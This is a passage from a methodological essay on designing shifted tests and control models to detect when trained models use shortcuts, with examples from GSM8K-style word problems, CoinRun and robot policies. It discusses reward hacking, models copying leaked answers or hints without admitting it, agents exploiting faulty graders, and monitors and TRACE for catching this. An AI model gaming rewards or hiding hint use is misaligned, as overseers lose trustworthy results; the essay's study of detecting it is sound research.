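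Bean and colleagues give similar advice about answer formats and complicated instructions, which can hurt weaker models more. They suggest testing these separately and allowing retries, so that a badly formatted answer doesn't count as a failure to solve the problem. In the running example, the experimenter should allow a retry only when the grader cannot read the answer, not when the model has clearly chosen option 2. If another language model extracts the final answers, the experimenter should compare a sample of its readings with a person's.

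Sometimes the experimenter can remove a demand instead of measuring it. Bean and colleagues note that arithmetic slips lower scores on GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school word problems meant to test reasoning. They propose letting models submit an expression for the grader to evaluate, such as "6 × 14 − 29" for the bakery problem. This works well as a separate test of whether a model can set up the equation. It can't replace the shifted test, because copying the digit doesn't give the model an expression to submit.

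### Matching shifted items to the original ones

The safest way to avoid new demands is to change only the reference number, not the problem. If the experimenter needs new problems, they should generate the original and shifted tests by the same procedure, then check that the two sets match in the following respects.

- Length. The stories should cover the same range of lengths, and so should their worked solutions. A model also needs the same room to write in both tests.
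- Vocabulary. Both sets should draw on the same words and topics, because a change of wording can remove a cue and make the text harder at the same time. Lewis and Mitchell met this problem when they tested analogies between short stories. The right answer often resembled the original story sentence by sentence, so they paraphrased it. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86% to 72%, but people's also fell, from 78% to 70%. With only 18 stories, it is hard to say whether GPT-4 had relied more on the resemblance.
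- Number size. The quantities should have the same number of digits and require carrying equally often. Bean and colleagues warn that questions from exams without calculators use numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, so results on them may not predict results on larger numbers.
- Steps. Each set should contain the same mix of operations in the same order. Even one extra operation per problem would cost the solver about three points.
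- Format. The layout, instructions, number of options and kinds of wrong option should be the same, and the right answer should appear equally often in each position. On the unparaphrased stories, GPT-4 got 18 out of 18 right when the correct story came first and 13 out of 18 when it came second, while people scored 78% either way.

The same applies to examples and practice. Millière and Rathkopf describe a study in which people who had received instructions and training outdid language models that had received neither on sentences with several nested clauses. When another researcher added a few examples to the models' prompts, the models did as well as people or better. If the original prompt contains two solved problems, the shifted prompt should also contain two, with reference numbers that do not reintroduce the shortcut.

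Averages can hide a mismatch, so the experimenter should compare the full distribution of each property, as well as combinations of properties. Two sets might have the same average story length and the same average number size, while only the shifted set puts the largest numbers in the longest stories. Even careful matching covers only the properties someone thought to list, and Wu and colleagues doubt that an objective measure of difficulty exists. The experimenter therefore still has to measure how much harder the shifted items are for a model that never had the shortcut.

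## Measuring the difficulty of the shift with control models

The experimenter needs a *control model* to measure any difference in difficulty that remains after matching. The control is trained on the same task and in the same way as the model under study, but without the shortcut. If its accuracy falls on the shifted test, the broken shortcut cannot be the reason, because the control never learned it.

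In *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures*, Rubio, Bello and colleagues (2026) explain that a change of conditions, such as a new telephone channel, makes almost any synthetic speech detector worse, including one that learned the right features. The failure of a shortcut, by contrast, hurts only the detectors that relied on it. A drop that the control model shares is therefore not evidence of a shortcut.

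### The excess drop

The basic design uses two models and two tests. Suppose that the shifted word problems have newly written stories as well as wrong digits, and that the models score as follows:

| Model | Original test | Shifted test | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 94% | 90% | 4 points |
| Result-rewarded | 96.4% | 54% | 42.4 points |

The *excess drop* is the result-rewarded model's fall in accuracy minus the control's:

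excess drop = (96.4 − 54) − (94 − 90) = 42.4 − 4 = 38.4 points.

The two shifted scores differ by 36 points, but that difference leaves out the 2.4 points that the shortcut added to the result-rewarded model's score on the original test.

These invented scores come from a model that copies the digit on 40% of items and otherwise solves problems as well as the control. On the original test, it gets all of the copied items right and 94% of the rest, which makes 40 + 0.6 × 94 = 96.4%. On the shifted test, every copied answer is wrong, so it scores 0.6 × 90 = 54%. In general, if a model copies on a share *k* of items and the control's accuracy falls by *d*, then

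excess drop = *k*(1 − *d*).

The excess drop here is 0.4 × 0.96 = 0.384. So when the shift is easy, the excess drop is only slightly smaller than the share of items on which the model copies, but the model's wrong answers give a more direct estimate of that share.

The experimenter can prevent the control model from learning the shortcut by leaving the reference numbers out of its training items, much as Wang and colleagues trained models without hints. But the control would then see reference numbers for the first time in the test. Including reference numbers with random last digits in its training items avoids this.

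Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, used random cues in this way, blending a handwritten digit into the corner of small photographs from ten classes. The digit was random in the controls' training images, but for the other networks it indicated the class in about 127 of every 128 training images. When the digits also matched the classes in the test images, a ResNet-18 control misclassified 4.2% of them and the shortcut-trained ResNet-18 misclassified 0.3%. With random digits in the test images, the error rates were 4.3% and 25.3%. Accuracy therefore fell by 0.1 points for the control and 25.0 points for the shortcut-trained network, an excess drop of 24.9 points. Because the control's score barely changed, a difference in the difficulty of the test images is unlikely to explain the excess drop. With the same cue, the excess drop for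 VGG-11, an older design, was 52.1 points, so each result applies to a particular combination of network and cue.

Using the original model, before any training on the task, as the control saves money but can give misleading results. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (Matton, Picard and colleagues, 2026) provides an example. The models judged whether solutions to mathematics problems were correct, and each solution came with an opinion, such as "I think this solution is correct". The opinion was strongly linked to the right judgement in training, and the researchers reversed the link for the test. They measured how often a model rated a correct solution above an incorrect one, which would be 0.5 by chance. Models trained with the link scored 0.062, and controls trained on balanced data scored 0.688. But the models scored only 0.113 before any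 fine-tuning, probably because language models already tend to agree with the user. With the untrained models as the control, the planted link would have seemed to have almost no effect.

Training can also have side effects that an untrained model lacks. *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI* (2025) reports that ordinary fine-tuning lowered performance on challenging shifted datasets by 5.13% for GPT-4o-mini and 10.95% for Gemini-2.0-Flash, while improving it on data like the training data. The training data had no planted shortcut, although it may have contained natural ones. A control should therefore get the same amount of training and the same settings as the model under study.

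### When the subtraction misleads

The subtraction assumes that, without the shortcut, the shift would have lowered the result-rewarded model's accuracy by as many points as it lowered the control's. This assumption can fail even if both models solve problems equally well, because accuracy cannot go below 0% or above 100%.

Suppose the experimenter uses the base-9 problems and the control falls from 94% to 20%. A model that copies on 40% of items would fall from 96.4% to 0.6 × 20 = 12%. It copies as often as before, but its excess drop would be only 84.4 − 74 = 10.4 points, because the shift is so hard that the model has little accuracy left to lose by copying.

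Very easy problems can also hide the difficulty of a shift. If the control solves almost everything in both tests, it may be skilled enough to handle a change that would lower a weaker model's score. When accuracy is near 100%, equal drops can reflect very different increases in errors. Falls from 99% to 95% and from 94% to 90% are both 4 points, but the first multiplies the number of errors by five and the second by less than two.

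Measuring relative changes instead creates other problems. Rubio and colleagues combine a detector's two kinds of error into one measure, then divide the increase in that measure by its starting value. When they added four seconds of silence or noise to one end of the fake recordings, the measure rose to about 0.26 for two of their detectors. One had started at 0.109 and the other at 0.004, so the relative increases were 1.43 and 63.73. An experimenter should report all four scores, so that readers can see whether the conclusion depends on the scale, and choose problems on which the control's score has room to rise or fall.

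A difference in skill between the models is harder to correct for. If a result-rewarded model has had less arithmetic practice than the control, larger numbers in the new stories will increase its excess drop even if it never copies on the shifted test.

Tsoy and Konstantinov found evidence of such a loss of skill. They retrained the last layer of shortcut-trained networks on images with random digits, while the earlier layers continued to learn from images with the shortcut. In ResNet-18, this removed about three-quarters of the extra errors. The remaining quarter suggests that part of the excess drop came from the earlier layers having become worse at representing the photographed objects, rather than from following the digit. For the word problems, the experimenter could look for a skill gap by testing both models with the last digit masked. If there is a gap, a fairer comparison would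 use a control saved earlier in training, when its masked score matched the result-rewarded model's.

Chance can still affect the excess drop. In the running example, with 1,000 items in each test, the choice of items gives the excess drop a standard error of about 2 points. Training runs that differ only in their random seed can also produce different results, and testing more items does not reduce that variation.

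In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained language models to explain the decisions of access-control rules, where a program can compute exactly which reasons are relevant. Two control models, trained with a reward based on this exact computation, ended with scores of 0.838 and 0.905. A model whose grader did not penalise irrelevant reasons ended at 0.667, so the faulty grader lowered the score by 0.171 or 0.238, depending on the control. A model whose grader had a milder fault reached 0.844, slightly better than one control and clearly worse than the other. In ten other runs, the grader that ignored irrelevant reasons lowered the score every time, but the size of the drop did not replicate.

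Sometimes runs of the same experiment have qualitatively different outcomes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of research on faulty graders, describes an experiment in which 5 of 10 runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the grader accepted. An average over those runs would describe none of them, and an experimenter with only one run could have found either a collapse or no problem at all.

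The experimenter therefore needs several runs of each kind and should report each one. If each model's drop varies between runs with a standard deviation of 5 points, the excess drop has a standard error of about 7 points with one run of each kind and about 3 with five.

### Inoculation by fine-tuning

A control model shows how much the shift lowers accuracy, but not why. Its 4-point fall could mean that the new stories require more skill or only that their style is unfamiliar. *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Schwartz and Smith, 2019) proposes a way to distinguish these two explanations, which is unrelated to inoculation prompting. The experimenter briefly trains the model on a small number of shifted items, then tests it again on other items from both the original and shifted sets.

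The experiments tested this on models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The models are small by current standards, but their results illustrate the three possible outcomes well.

In the word-overlap test, the second sentence ended with the irrelevant words "and true is true". After training on 100 such examples, less than 0.03% of the size of its original training data, a model called ESIM recovered over 90% of the lost accuracy and still did well on the original test. Liu and colleagues conclude that the model had failed because of a gap in its training data, not because it was unable to understand the sentences.

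Training on misspelled sentences did not close much of the gap, and accuracy on the original test stayed the same. A version of ESIM that took individual letters as input did no better, so the difficulty was not simply that the model failed to recognise misspelled words.

**Accuracy on the original test falls.** On the numerical-reasoning test, ESIM closed the whole gap after 100 examples but became substantially worse at the original task. It probably did not learn arithmetic from so few examples. Liu and colleagues found that three simple rules could solve over 80% of the test. For instance, 35% of the examples contained "more than" or "less than" in the second sentence, and the right answer for 95% of these was "neither".

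The last result shows that fine-tuning can teach a model a new shortcut, which makes a difficult test look easy. Something similar probably happened in a reading test with a distracting sentence at the end of every passage. A model closed more than 60% of the gap after 400 examples, but it could have done this by learning to ignore the last sentence. In the running example, 100 items might be enough to teach a model any fixed rule behind the wrong digits, which is another reason to draw those digits at random. The experimenter should also test the retrained model on items without reference numbers, where no rule about the digit can help.

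Gupta, Bhat and colleagues (2021), in *Is My Model Using the Right Evidence?*, saw the same trade-off in a larger model that judged statements about tables. They trained the model on 100 statements altered so that the right answer changed. Accuracy on such statements rose from 51.5% to 57.9%, but accuracy on the original test fell from 74.9% to 67.4%. Using 300 examples did not help further. They suspect that the model had relied on patterns in the original data that did not hold for the altered statements.

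For a planted shortcut, inoculating the control is more informative than inoculating the result-rewarded model. If the control returns to 94% on the shifted test, the new stories were merely unfamiliar, and the experimenter can make them more like the old ones. If it stays at 90%, the stories are harder or some of the items are faulty. A quick recovery by the result-rewarded model is ambiguous. The model may have gotten used to a new style, or it may have been able to solve the problems all along and stopped copying once it saw wrong digits. A model that only learned to copy may not recover at all, because it would have to learn to solve word problems from 100 examples.

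Inoculation needs its own control, since extra training of any kind can change a model. *Stable but Wrong* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) compared retraining on examples aimed at a known error with retraining on the same number of general examples. The targeted examples reduced the error more effectively and caused no evident harm to comparable models without the error. An experimenter who inoculates a model with 100 shifted word problems should likewise train another copy on 100 additional unshifted ones.

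### A statistic for the cue's share of the difficulty

Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun propose a related measure in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*. They start from datasets in which a cue usually but not always matches the label. In Waterbirds, for example, most water birds appear on water backgrounds and most land birds on land backgrounds. Each combination of bird and background is a group, and an ordinary model tends to do worst on a group that contradicts the usual pairing.

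The researchers train a second model of the same design, but give each image a weight inversely proportional to the size of its group. Mistakes on the rare combinations then cost as much in total as mistakes on the common ones, which penalises the model for relying on the background. Their statistic *K* compares how well the two models explain the correct labels of the worst group:

*K* = log [P(labels | images, penalised model) / P(labels | images, ordinary model)].

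For instance, if the penalised model gave an image's correct label a probability of 0.75 and the ordinary model gave it 0.20, the natural logarithm of the ratio would be 1.32. A positive *K* means that discouraging use of the cue helps on the worst group, so the cue causes much of that group's difficulty. If *K* is near zero or negative, the difficulty has some other source.

Waterbirds has a *K* of 1.32, and NICO++, a collection of photographs of objects in varied settings, has a *K* of −0.47. Methods score much lower on NICO++ than on Waterbirds, so an experimenter who judged a test by how far it lowered scores would choose NICO++, even though the cue seems to matter least there.

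Several checks suggest that *K* measures what it should. It rose when the researchers strengthened the link between cue and label, and fell when they made the backgrounds of linked images noisier. A copy of Waterbirds with urban and rural backgrounds had the same *K* as the original. But *K* requires accurate group labels and depends on the type of model, so values from different types are not comparable.

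Bell and colleagues also propose three tests of a benchmark:

- *ERM failure*. Ordinary training, or "empirical risk minimisation", should produce a model that does much worse on some groups than on others.
- *Discriminative power*. Different training methods should get different scores on the worst group.
- *Convergent validity*. The benchmark should rank methods much as other benchmarks with a similar *K* do, and agree less with benchmarks whose *K* is different.

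One image benchmark, ImageNetBG, fails all three. The standard deviation of an ordinary model's accuracy across its groups is only 0.65 points, so there is hardly a worst group to improve. On NICO++ the standard deviation is 11.1 points, close to the 12.7 on Waterbirds. Unequal accuracy alone therefore doesn't show that a cue is responsible, so *K* is useful alongside the first test.

The original version of *K* does not work for the running example, because no training item has a wrong digit and there is no rare group to weight more heavily. The control can replace the penalised model. If the control gave the right option a probability of 0.90 on every shifted item and the result-rewarded model gave that option 0.54, *K* would be log(0.90/0.54), or about 0.51. Both models are tested on the same items, so difficulty that affects them equally largely cancels out, but unequal skill can distort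 this version of *K* just as it distorts the excess drop.

### An acceptance rule

These methods can be combined into a rule that a shift should pass before the experimenter tests any model of interest on it. Otherwise, the experimenter might keep a shift that gave a welcome result and find fault with one that didn't. The check needs separate pilot models, for example five controls and five result-rewarded models that have clearly learned the shortcut. The experimenter accepts the shift only if it meets four conditions:

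1. The controls score between 80% and 97% on the original test and fall by no more than 5 points on average on the shifted one.
2. Training the controls on 100 shifted items does not lower their original accuracy by more than 2 points beyond any loss from training on 100 original items. No simple rule that ignores the stories solves more than about 25% of the shifted items.
3. Every shortcut-trained pilot has an excess drop of at least 20 points relative to the average control, and a positive *K*.
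4. A second shift, built differently, ranks the pilots in roughly the same order. The pilots for this comparison should include some trained with a less reliable digit, so that there are real differences to rank.

The thresholds are a matter of judgement, but the experimenter should fix them in advance. If the control models' score falls by 5 points, the excess drop understates the share of copied items by only a twentieth. A 20-point minimum is well above the standard error of about 3 points in the earlier example with five runs of each kind. The 25% limit is the expected score of a model that uses only the fact that the digit is always wrong.

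The third condition guards against shifts that leave the shortcut working, which are common in practice. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (2025) examined datasets that researchers use to test models trained on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. Models trained on most of these datasets relied on SQuAD's shortcuts at least as much as a SQuAD-trained model did, so those datasets evidently contain the same shortcuts.

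In the running example, the control loses 4 points and the excess drop is 38.4 points, both within the limits. The base-9 test fails the first condition because the controls lose far more than 5 points. A test where the digit is always one above the correct option fails the second because a rule that only reads the reference number solves every item. New stories about orchards and railways with the old numbering fail the third because the shortcut-trained pilots keep their high scores.

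If a shift fails the first condition, inoculating the controls can help the experimenter decide whether to make the items more familiar or easier. The revised shift then needs new items and newly trained pilots, because repeatedly adjusting a test against the same ten models may produce one that works only for those models.

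## Telling from a model's errors which route it took

A model that scores 54% on the shifted word problems may have copied the digit on 40% of them and solved most of the rest, or it may have ignored the digit and be bad at arithmetic. Accuracy alone doesn't distinguish these cases, and comparing it with a control model's accuracy distinguishes them only if the two models are equally skilled.

The wrong answers are more informative. If the last digit points to a wrong option on every item, a model that follows the shortcut will choose that option far more often than the other three wrong ones, whereas a model that is bad at arithmetic will usually spread its errors over all four.

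A model's *shortcut rate* is the share of conflict items on which it gives the shortcut's answer. Randomised digits still point to the correct answer on a fifth of the items, so those items are excluded. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), which tests whether models admit to using hints, has no items to exclude, because every hint points to a wrong option.

### Estimating how often a model copies

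The shortcut rate slightly overstates copying, because some honest mistakes land on the cued option. A simple model corrects for this. Suppose that each item has *k* options and that a share π of the answers copy the cue. The rest follow the approved method with accuracy *a*, and their errors fall evenly on the *k* − 1 wrong options. Then

P(correct) = (1 − π)*a*

P(cue answer) = π + (1 − π)(1 − *a*)/(*k* − 1)

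P(other errors) = (1 − π)(1 − *a*)(*k* − 2)/(*k* − 1).

For the word problems, let *k* = 5, π = 0.4 and *a* = 0.9. The model gets 0.6 × 0.9 = 54% of the items right. It gives the cue answer on 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1/4 = 41.5% of them and makes other errors on the remaining 4.5%.

An experimenter who sees only these three percentages can work backwards. The other errors cover three options, so each of those options attracted 1.5% of the answers. Honest mistakes should have brought the cued option another 1.5%, which leaves 41.5 − 1.5 = 40% for copying. In general,

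π = P(cue answer) − P(other errors)/(*k* − 2)

*a* = P(correct)/(1 − π).

The second formula gives 54/60, or 90%. With 1,000 items, the standard error of π is about 1.6 points. If the model had never copied and had solved only 54% of the problems, each wrong option would have received 11.5% of the answers, and the estimate of π would be zero. The estimate would also be zero for a model that guessed on every item, although that model's shortcut rate would be 20%.

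The method fails when items have only two options, because the cue answer is then the only wrong answer. P(cue answer) equals 1 − P(correct), so the second equation repeats the first. A score of 54% fits a model that copies on 40% of items and solves 90% of the rest, one that never copies and solves 54%, or one that copies on 46% and solves all the rest. The experimenter would have to take *a* from a control model. If the control scored 90%, π would be 1 − 0.54/0.90 = 40%, but only if both models solve problems equally well.

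The formulas also hold only if the model uses no third rule. *Shortcut Before Circuit* (2026) describes a measure designed to distinguish a rule based on recency from one based on rarity. The measure gave clear readings even for some models that used neither rule and relied on a position shortcut instead. In the running example, a model that always chose option 1 would look like one that guesses, so the experimenter should also count how often the model chooses each position.

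### Testing the assumption of even errors

Language models' errors are usually far from evenly spread across the wrong options. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time on average, whereas evenly spread errors would have matched a third of the time. If the models erred independently, they would agree roughly 60% of the time when three-quarters of the errors on each question fell on one tempting option. More accurate models chose the same wrong option more often. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

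People make shared mistakes too. *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving* (2026) found that on some puzzles many participants submitted the same wrong solution, probably because the examples also fitted a simpler, incorrect rule.

Uneven errors distort the estimate if the last digit always points to the most tempting wrong option, such as 84 in the bakery problem. If a model never copied, solved 54% of the problems and made the tempting mistake on the other 46%, all its wrong answers would match the cue. The formula would then put π at 46% instead of zero.

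Drawing the wrong digits at random prevents this, because they then point to the tempting option only a quarter of the time. Honest mistakes therefore land on the cued option a quarter of the time on average, as the formula assumes. The experimenter can check this with the control model. If it makes 100 errors, 25 should fall on the cued options, give or take 4. A count of 40 would suggest that the digits are not random or that the control has learned to use them.

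Another approach is to ask every question with and without the cue. Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, did this with four language models, which had to answer without written reasoning. The cue was a sentence such as "A subject expert chose option X", where X was a randomly chosen wrong option. The researchers had not trained the models to follow it. Without any cue, the models gave the right answer 49.2% of the time. With the expert cue, they gave the right answer 30.0% of the time and the cued answer 52.4% of the time.

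Ravikiran and Vohra also did a count using only questions that the model had first answered correctly, to exclude those it would have got wrong anyway. On these, the models switched to the expert's wrong option 41.1% of the time. This correction can be large. Across four kinds of cue, GPT-5.4 gave the cued answer 21.4% of the time, but only 10.1% of the time on questions it had first answered correctly.

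Any change to the prompt would cause some switching. Ravikiran and Vohra also tested an irrelevant sentence of similar length, but did not report how often it made models switch to the same wrong option. Random switching is unlikely to explain 41.1%, but it could explain the 1.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 when the cue was another AI assistant's answer. For the word problems, the experimenter could compare items where the last digit is wrong, items where it is masked, and items where one of the irrelevant digits is changed.

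### Competent failure in CoinRun

When a model acts instead of choosing an option, its distinctive error can be a whole course of action. For example, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so running to the end earned the same reward as seeking the coin. In testing, the researchers put the coin in a random reachable place. The agents generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end.

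In a test like this, the agent has three main outcomes: it can reach the coin, reach the end without it, or die or get stuck on the way. *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), an earlier blog post about the experiment, plots how often each of the two kinds of failure occurred for agents trained with different shares of randomly placed coins. In a comment on the post, adamShimi noted that randomising the coin's position in just 2% of training levels cut the frequency of running to the end without it to about a third, and that dying or getting stuck became more common as the training levels became more varied. A success rate alone would not show these opposite trends, because it counts both kinds of failure together.

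The published frequencies do not add up to 100% because Langosco and colleagues measured how often the agent died and how often it got stuck on the training levels, and how often it missed the coin on the shifted levels. An experimenter should count all three outcomes on the shifted levels to know what happened there.

The success rate can also make an agent look as if it is seeking the coin when it is not. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the *CoinRun* experiment with different scoring, and their agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 shifted levels. But a program that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.50%, because the coin was often on the way. The researchers think their agent did slightly better because it had learned to avoid monsters and other hazards. In one level, the trained agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind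 it. An agent trained with their own method did turn back for the coin, but got it in only 71.70% of levels.

Levels in which the coin lies on the way to the end are not conflict items, because both routes collect it. Langosco and colleagues allowed for this by measuring how often an agent would run through an invisible coin. Their agents missed the real coin less often than the invisible one, so the agents may not have ignored it completely.

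Running to the end is stronger evidence of a shortcut than dying or getting stuck. Reaching the end requires recognising obstacles and timing jumps, so the shift cannot have badly damaged the agent's ability to play. An agent that falls into the first pit could have been heading for the coin or for the end. In slides about the experiment, Langosco and colleagues give the example of an agent that fails after they change the contrast of its view, which is also weak evidence of which route it had learned.

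Langosco and colleagues also tested a way to quantify this distinction. They calculated how probable a path would be if the agent were heading for some goal, and how probable it would be if the agent were following a fixed rule for reacting to its immediate surroundings. On artificial paths through a small grid, the method gave paths that led efficiently to the wrong place a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed, and paths that mostly wandered at random about 7%. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

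Even when a model fails competently, its behaviour may fit several shortcuts. The CoinRun agents could have learned to run right or to go to the end wall, which look the same in an ordinary level. When the researchers let agents pass through the wall, the agents kept running right all 114 times they reached it, which supports the first rule. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate replication, reproduced the main result. Agents trained with the coin at the end typically ignored a coin in the middle, while agents trained with coins throughout the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere in the level.

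### Success and shortcut attempts in robots

*When Listening Becomes Easier* (Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar distinction to models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. In one simulated experiment, the robot had to pick up a bowl from one of two locations. During training, each instruction always came with its own camera angle, so a model could tell which task to do without reading the instruction. The test swapped the camera angles.

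The researchers counted a trial as a shortcut attempt if the gripper was closer to the wrong bowl location when it first closed, even if the robot then fumbled the bowl. A trial could not count as both a success and a shortcut attempt. The table gives average results for four models when the camera angles differed most, and its last column covers the remaining trials.

| Model | Success with familiar pairs | Success with swapped pairs | Shortcut attempts with swapped pairs | Neither |
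|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 62% | 10% | 0% | 90% |
| SmolVLA-V1 | 37% | 4% | 45% | 51% |
| MiniVLA | 50% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| π₀ (a model's name, unrelated to the share π) | 70% | 0% | 99% | 1% |

All four models succeeded on at most 10% of the swapped trials, but they failed for different reasons. MiniVLA and π₀ almost always attempted the task that matched the camera angle. SmolVLA never did, and mostly failed in some other way. Because a model could fail at both tasks, the researchers had a third outcome, which a two-option question lacks.

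A cue can affect a model even when the shortcut rate is zero. Gerigk and colleagues also tried a training method that makes visual cues to the task less reliable, so that the model depends more on the instruction. It raised SmolVLA's success on swapped pairs from 10% to 73%. Part of this may have been general improvement, since success on familiar pairs also rose, from 62% to 74%. But in a second simulator, where the background colour was the cue, success on swapped pairs rose from 5% to 86% while success on familiar pairs fell slightly, from 98% to 95%. SmolVLA had made no shortcut attempts in either simulator, so the conflicting cue had probably disrupted its actions without making it attempt the other task.

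How often a model takes the shortcut can also depend on the strength of the cue. On a real robot, SmolVLA never attempted the shortcut when only the cup's colour conflicted with the instruction, but it did in 27.5% of trials when the background conflicted too. This comparison used one trained model per condition, so it is weaker evidence than the simulations, which used three.

### Models that mix the two routes

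A model may follow the approved method on easy items and copy only when it gets stuck. Suppose it solves 90% of the shifted word problems and copies the digit on the other 10%. It scores 90%, the same as the control, so the shifted score alone does not reveal the shortcut. But all of its errors are cue answers. The formulas give π = 10% and *a* = 100%, because the model makes no mistakes on the items where it does not copy. If the estimate of *a* is clearly higher than the control's accuracy, the model is probably copying mainly on hard items.

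The results of Ravikiran and Vohra fit this pattern. Under the expert cue, 17.6% of answers were neither right nor the cued option. For questions with five to ten options, the formulas give a π of 46–50% and an *a* of 56–60%. This estimate of *a* is well above the models' 49.2% accuracy without a cue. The paper's figures also imply that the models gave the cued answer on roughly 63% of the questions they had not first answered correctly, compared with 41.1% of those they had. Chance agreement is unlikely to explain the whole difference. To look for the same pattern in the word problems, the experimenter can group the items by how often several control models solve them and estimate π for each group.

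A model may also reason correctly and then copy the cue. On the bakery problem, it might write 6 × 14 − 29 = 55 and choose option 2, which shows 84. The mixture estimate correctly counts this as a copied answer, but that does not mean the model could not solve the problem. The experimenter should record the result of the written calculation separately from the chosen option. A model can also switch to the cued answer within its reasoning, as in the cube problem, where the model trained by Wang and colleagues replaced its own result with the leaked answer.

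Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, looked for such influences inside three small language models. They asked multiple-choice questions first without a hint and then with hints towards each option, and sorted the hinted responses into three main groups. In "motivated" responses, the model switched to the hinted option. In "resistant" responses, it kept its original answer instead. In "aligned" responses, it had already chosen the hinted option before the hint was added. The models resisted hints most often on algebra word problems and switched much more often on common-sense questions.

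The researchers then trained classifiers to identify the hinted option from the model's internal activity, using only responses whose written reasoning did not mention the hint. The classifiers did well at the start of the reasoning, fell almost to chance in the middle and improved again near the end. This would fit a model that works on the problem for a while and returns to the hint when it chooses an answer. But for two of the models, the classifiers identified the hinted option at the end with over 86% accuracy even when the final answer did not follow the hint. Information about a cue can therefore be present in a model without determining its answer.

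### Cutting the reasoning short

Wang and colleagues developed a second source of evidence, TRACE (Truncated Reasoning AUC Evaluation), which does not need a shifted test. It relies on the idea that using a shortcut usually takes less work than solving the problem. They cut off a model's written reasoning at various points, make the model answer immediately and record the average reward at each point. The TRACE score is the area under the curve of average reward against the share of the reasoning kept.

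On an original word problem, a model that copies the digit could answer correctly before any reasoning, so its score would be close to 1. Suppose a model using the approved method has to guess, with a 20% chance of being right, until it has written 80% of its solution, and is always right after that. Its score would be 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.36. Wang and colleagues count a score as high if it exceeds the model's average score before reinforcement learning.

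They compared TRACE with monitors, which were language models that read the reasoning and judged whether it exploited a loophole. They measured detection by F1, which has a maximum of 1 and combines the share of flagged responses that used the shortcut with the share of shortcut responses that were flagged. In one test, a model trained with leaked answers responded to problems with and without leaks. TRACE scored close to 1 in mathematics, where the monitors scored about 0.7, and about 0.6 in programming, where they scored less than 0.1. When only some of the mathematics training data contained a loophole, TRACE still scored above 0.8 once the model had learned to exploit it.

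TRACE can also help when nobody knows what the shortcut is. Wang and colleagues sorted responses into two groups by their TRACE scores alone and asked a language model to compare the groups. The language model correctly identified the leaked answers disguised as question numbers. Reasoning length could not replace the TRACE score, because it changed similarly whether or not a model had learned the shortcut.

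The researchers used their wrong-hint test to decide which responses really depended on leaked answers. The leak-detection results therefore show that TRACE agrees well with that test, not that it is more accurate.

A model can also get a high TRACE score without using the shortcut. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a model's immediate answer to forecasting questions matched its usual answer after reasoning 67% of the time. The reasoning mostly made the model more confident in an answer it already favoured. Wang and colleagues warn that a model may also keep writing long after it has found the answer, which raises its score. They suggest measuring this effect on problems without loopholes. If the original model already uses the shortcut, the threshold will be too high and the test can miss shortcut use.

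Multiple-choice questions are a particular weakness. Wang and colleagues found that models trained on them rely less on their written reasoning, and many current models can solve the bakery problem without writing anything down. Cutting the reasoning short on conflict items would help. A model that immediately chooses option 4 has probably solved the problem quickly, while one that immediately chooses option 2 across many items with random wrong digits is copying.

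## What the test can show about rewarding reasoning instead of results

Suppose that a shifted test passes every check described so far, and that the result-rewarded model copies the digit on 40% of the word problems while the reasoning-rewarded model hardly ever does. It would be natural to conclude that rewarding a model's reasoning makes it generalise better. A sceptic could reply that the experimenter rigged the test:

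1. The experimenter chose a shift on which the approved method gives the right answer and the shortcut gives a wrong one.
2. On such a shift, a model that follows the approved method will score well and a model that copies will score badly, whatever their training.
3. The reasoning-rewarded model's higher score therefore shows only that it followed the approved method more often.
4. With a different shift, the experimenter could have made the copying model win.
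5. So the gap in scores is not evidence that approved methods generalise better than shortcuts.

The experimenter can easily confirm the fourth premise by deleting "of 14 rolls" from the bakery problem and leaving the reference numbers alone. The approved method then no longer leads to an answer, but the digit still does. On items like this, the solver would have to guess and score about 20%, while the copier would score 100%.

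The objection is correct, because the three requirements for a shifted test determine in advance which route will score higher. But they don't determine which route each kind of training will produce, which matters when choosing between the two rewards. The model rewarded for results might have learned to solve the problems, and the model rewarded for reasoning might have written sound steps and copied the digit anyway.

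This reply only supports a claim about one cue, one kind of model and two particular rewards. It doesn't show how often shifts in real use break shortcuts but leave approved methods intact. It is also weaker if the reasoning reward directly penalises the behaviour the test counts, as in an experiment by Yang and colleagues. They found that an irrelevant tag made models search the web on mathematics problems, and tried to prevent this by rewarding individual decisions, with a second language model judging whether each tool call was necessary. A right answer earned one point, and each unnecessary call subtracted half a point. With this penalty, the tag resembling a web-index entry no longer raised the search rate on grade-school problems.

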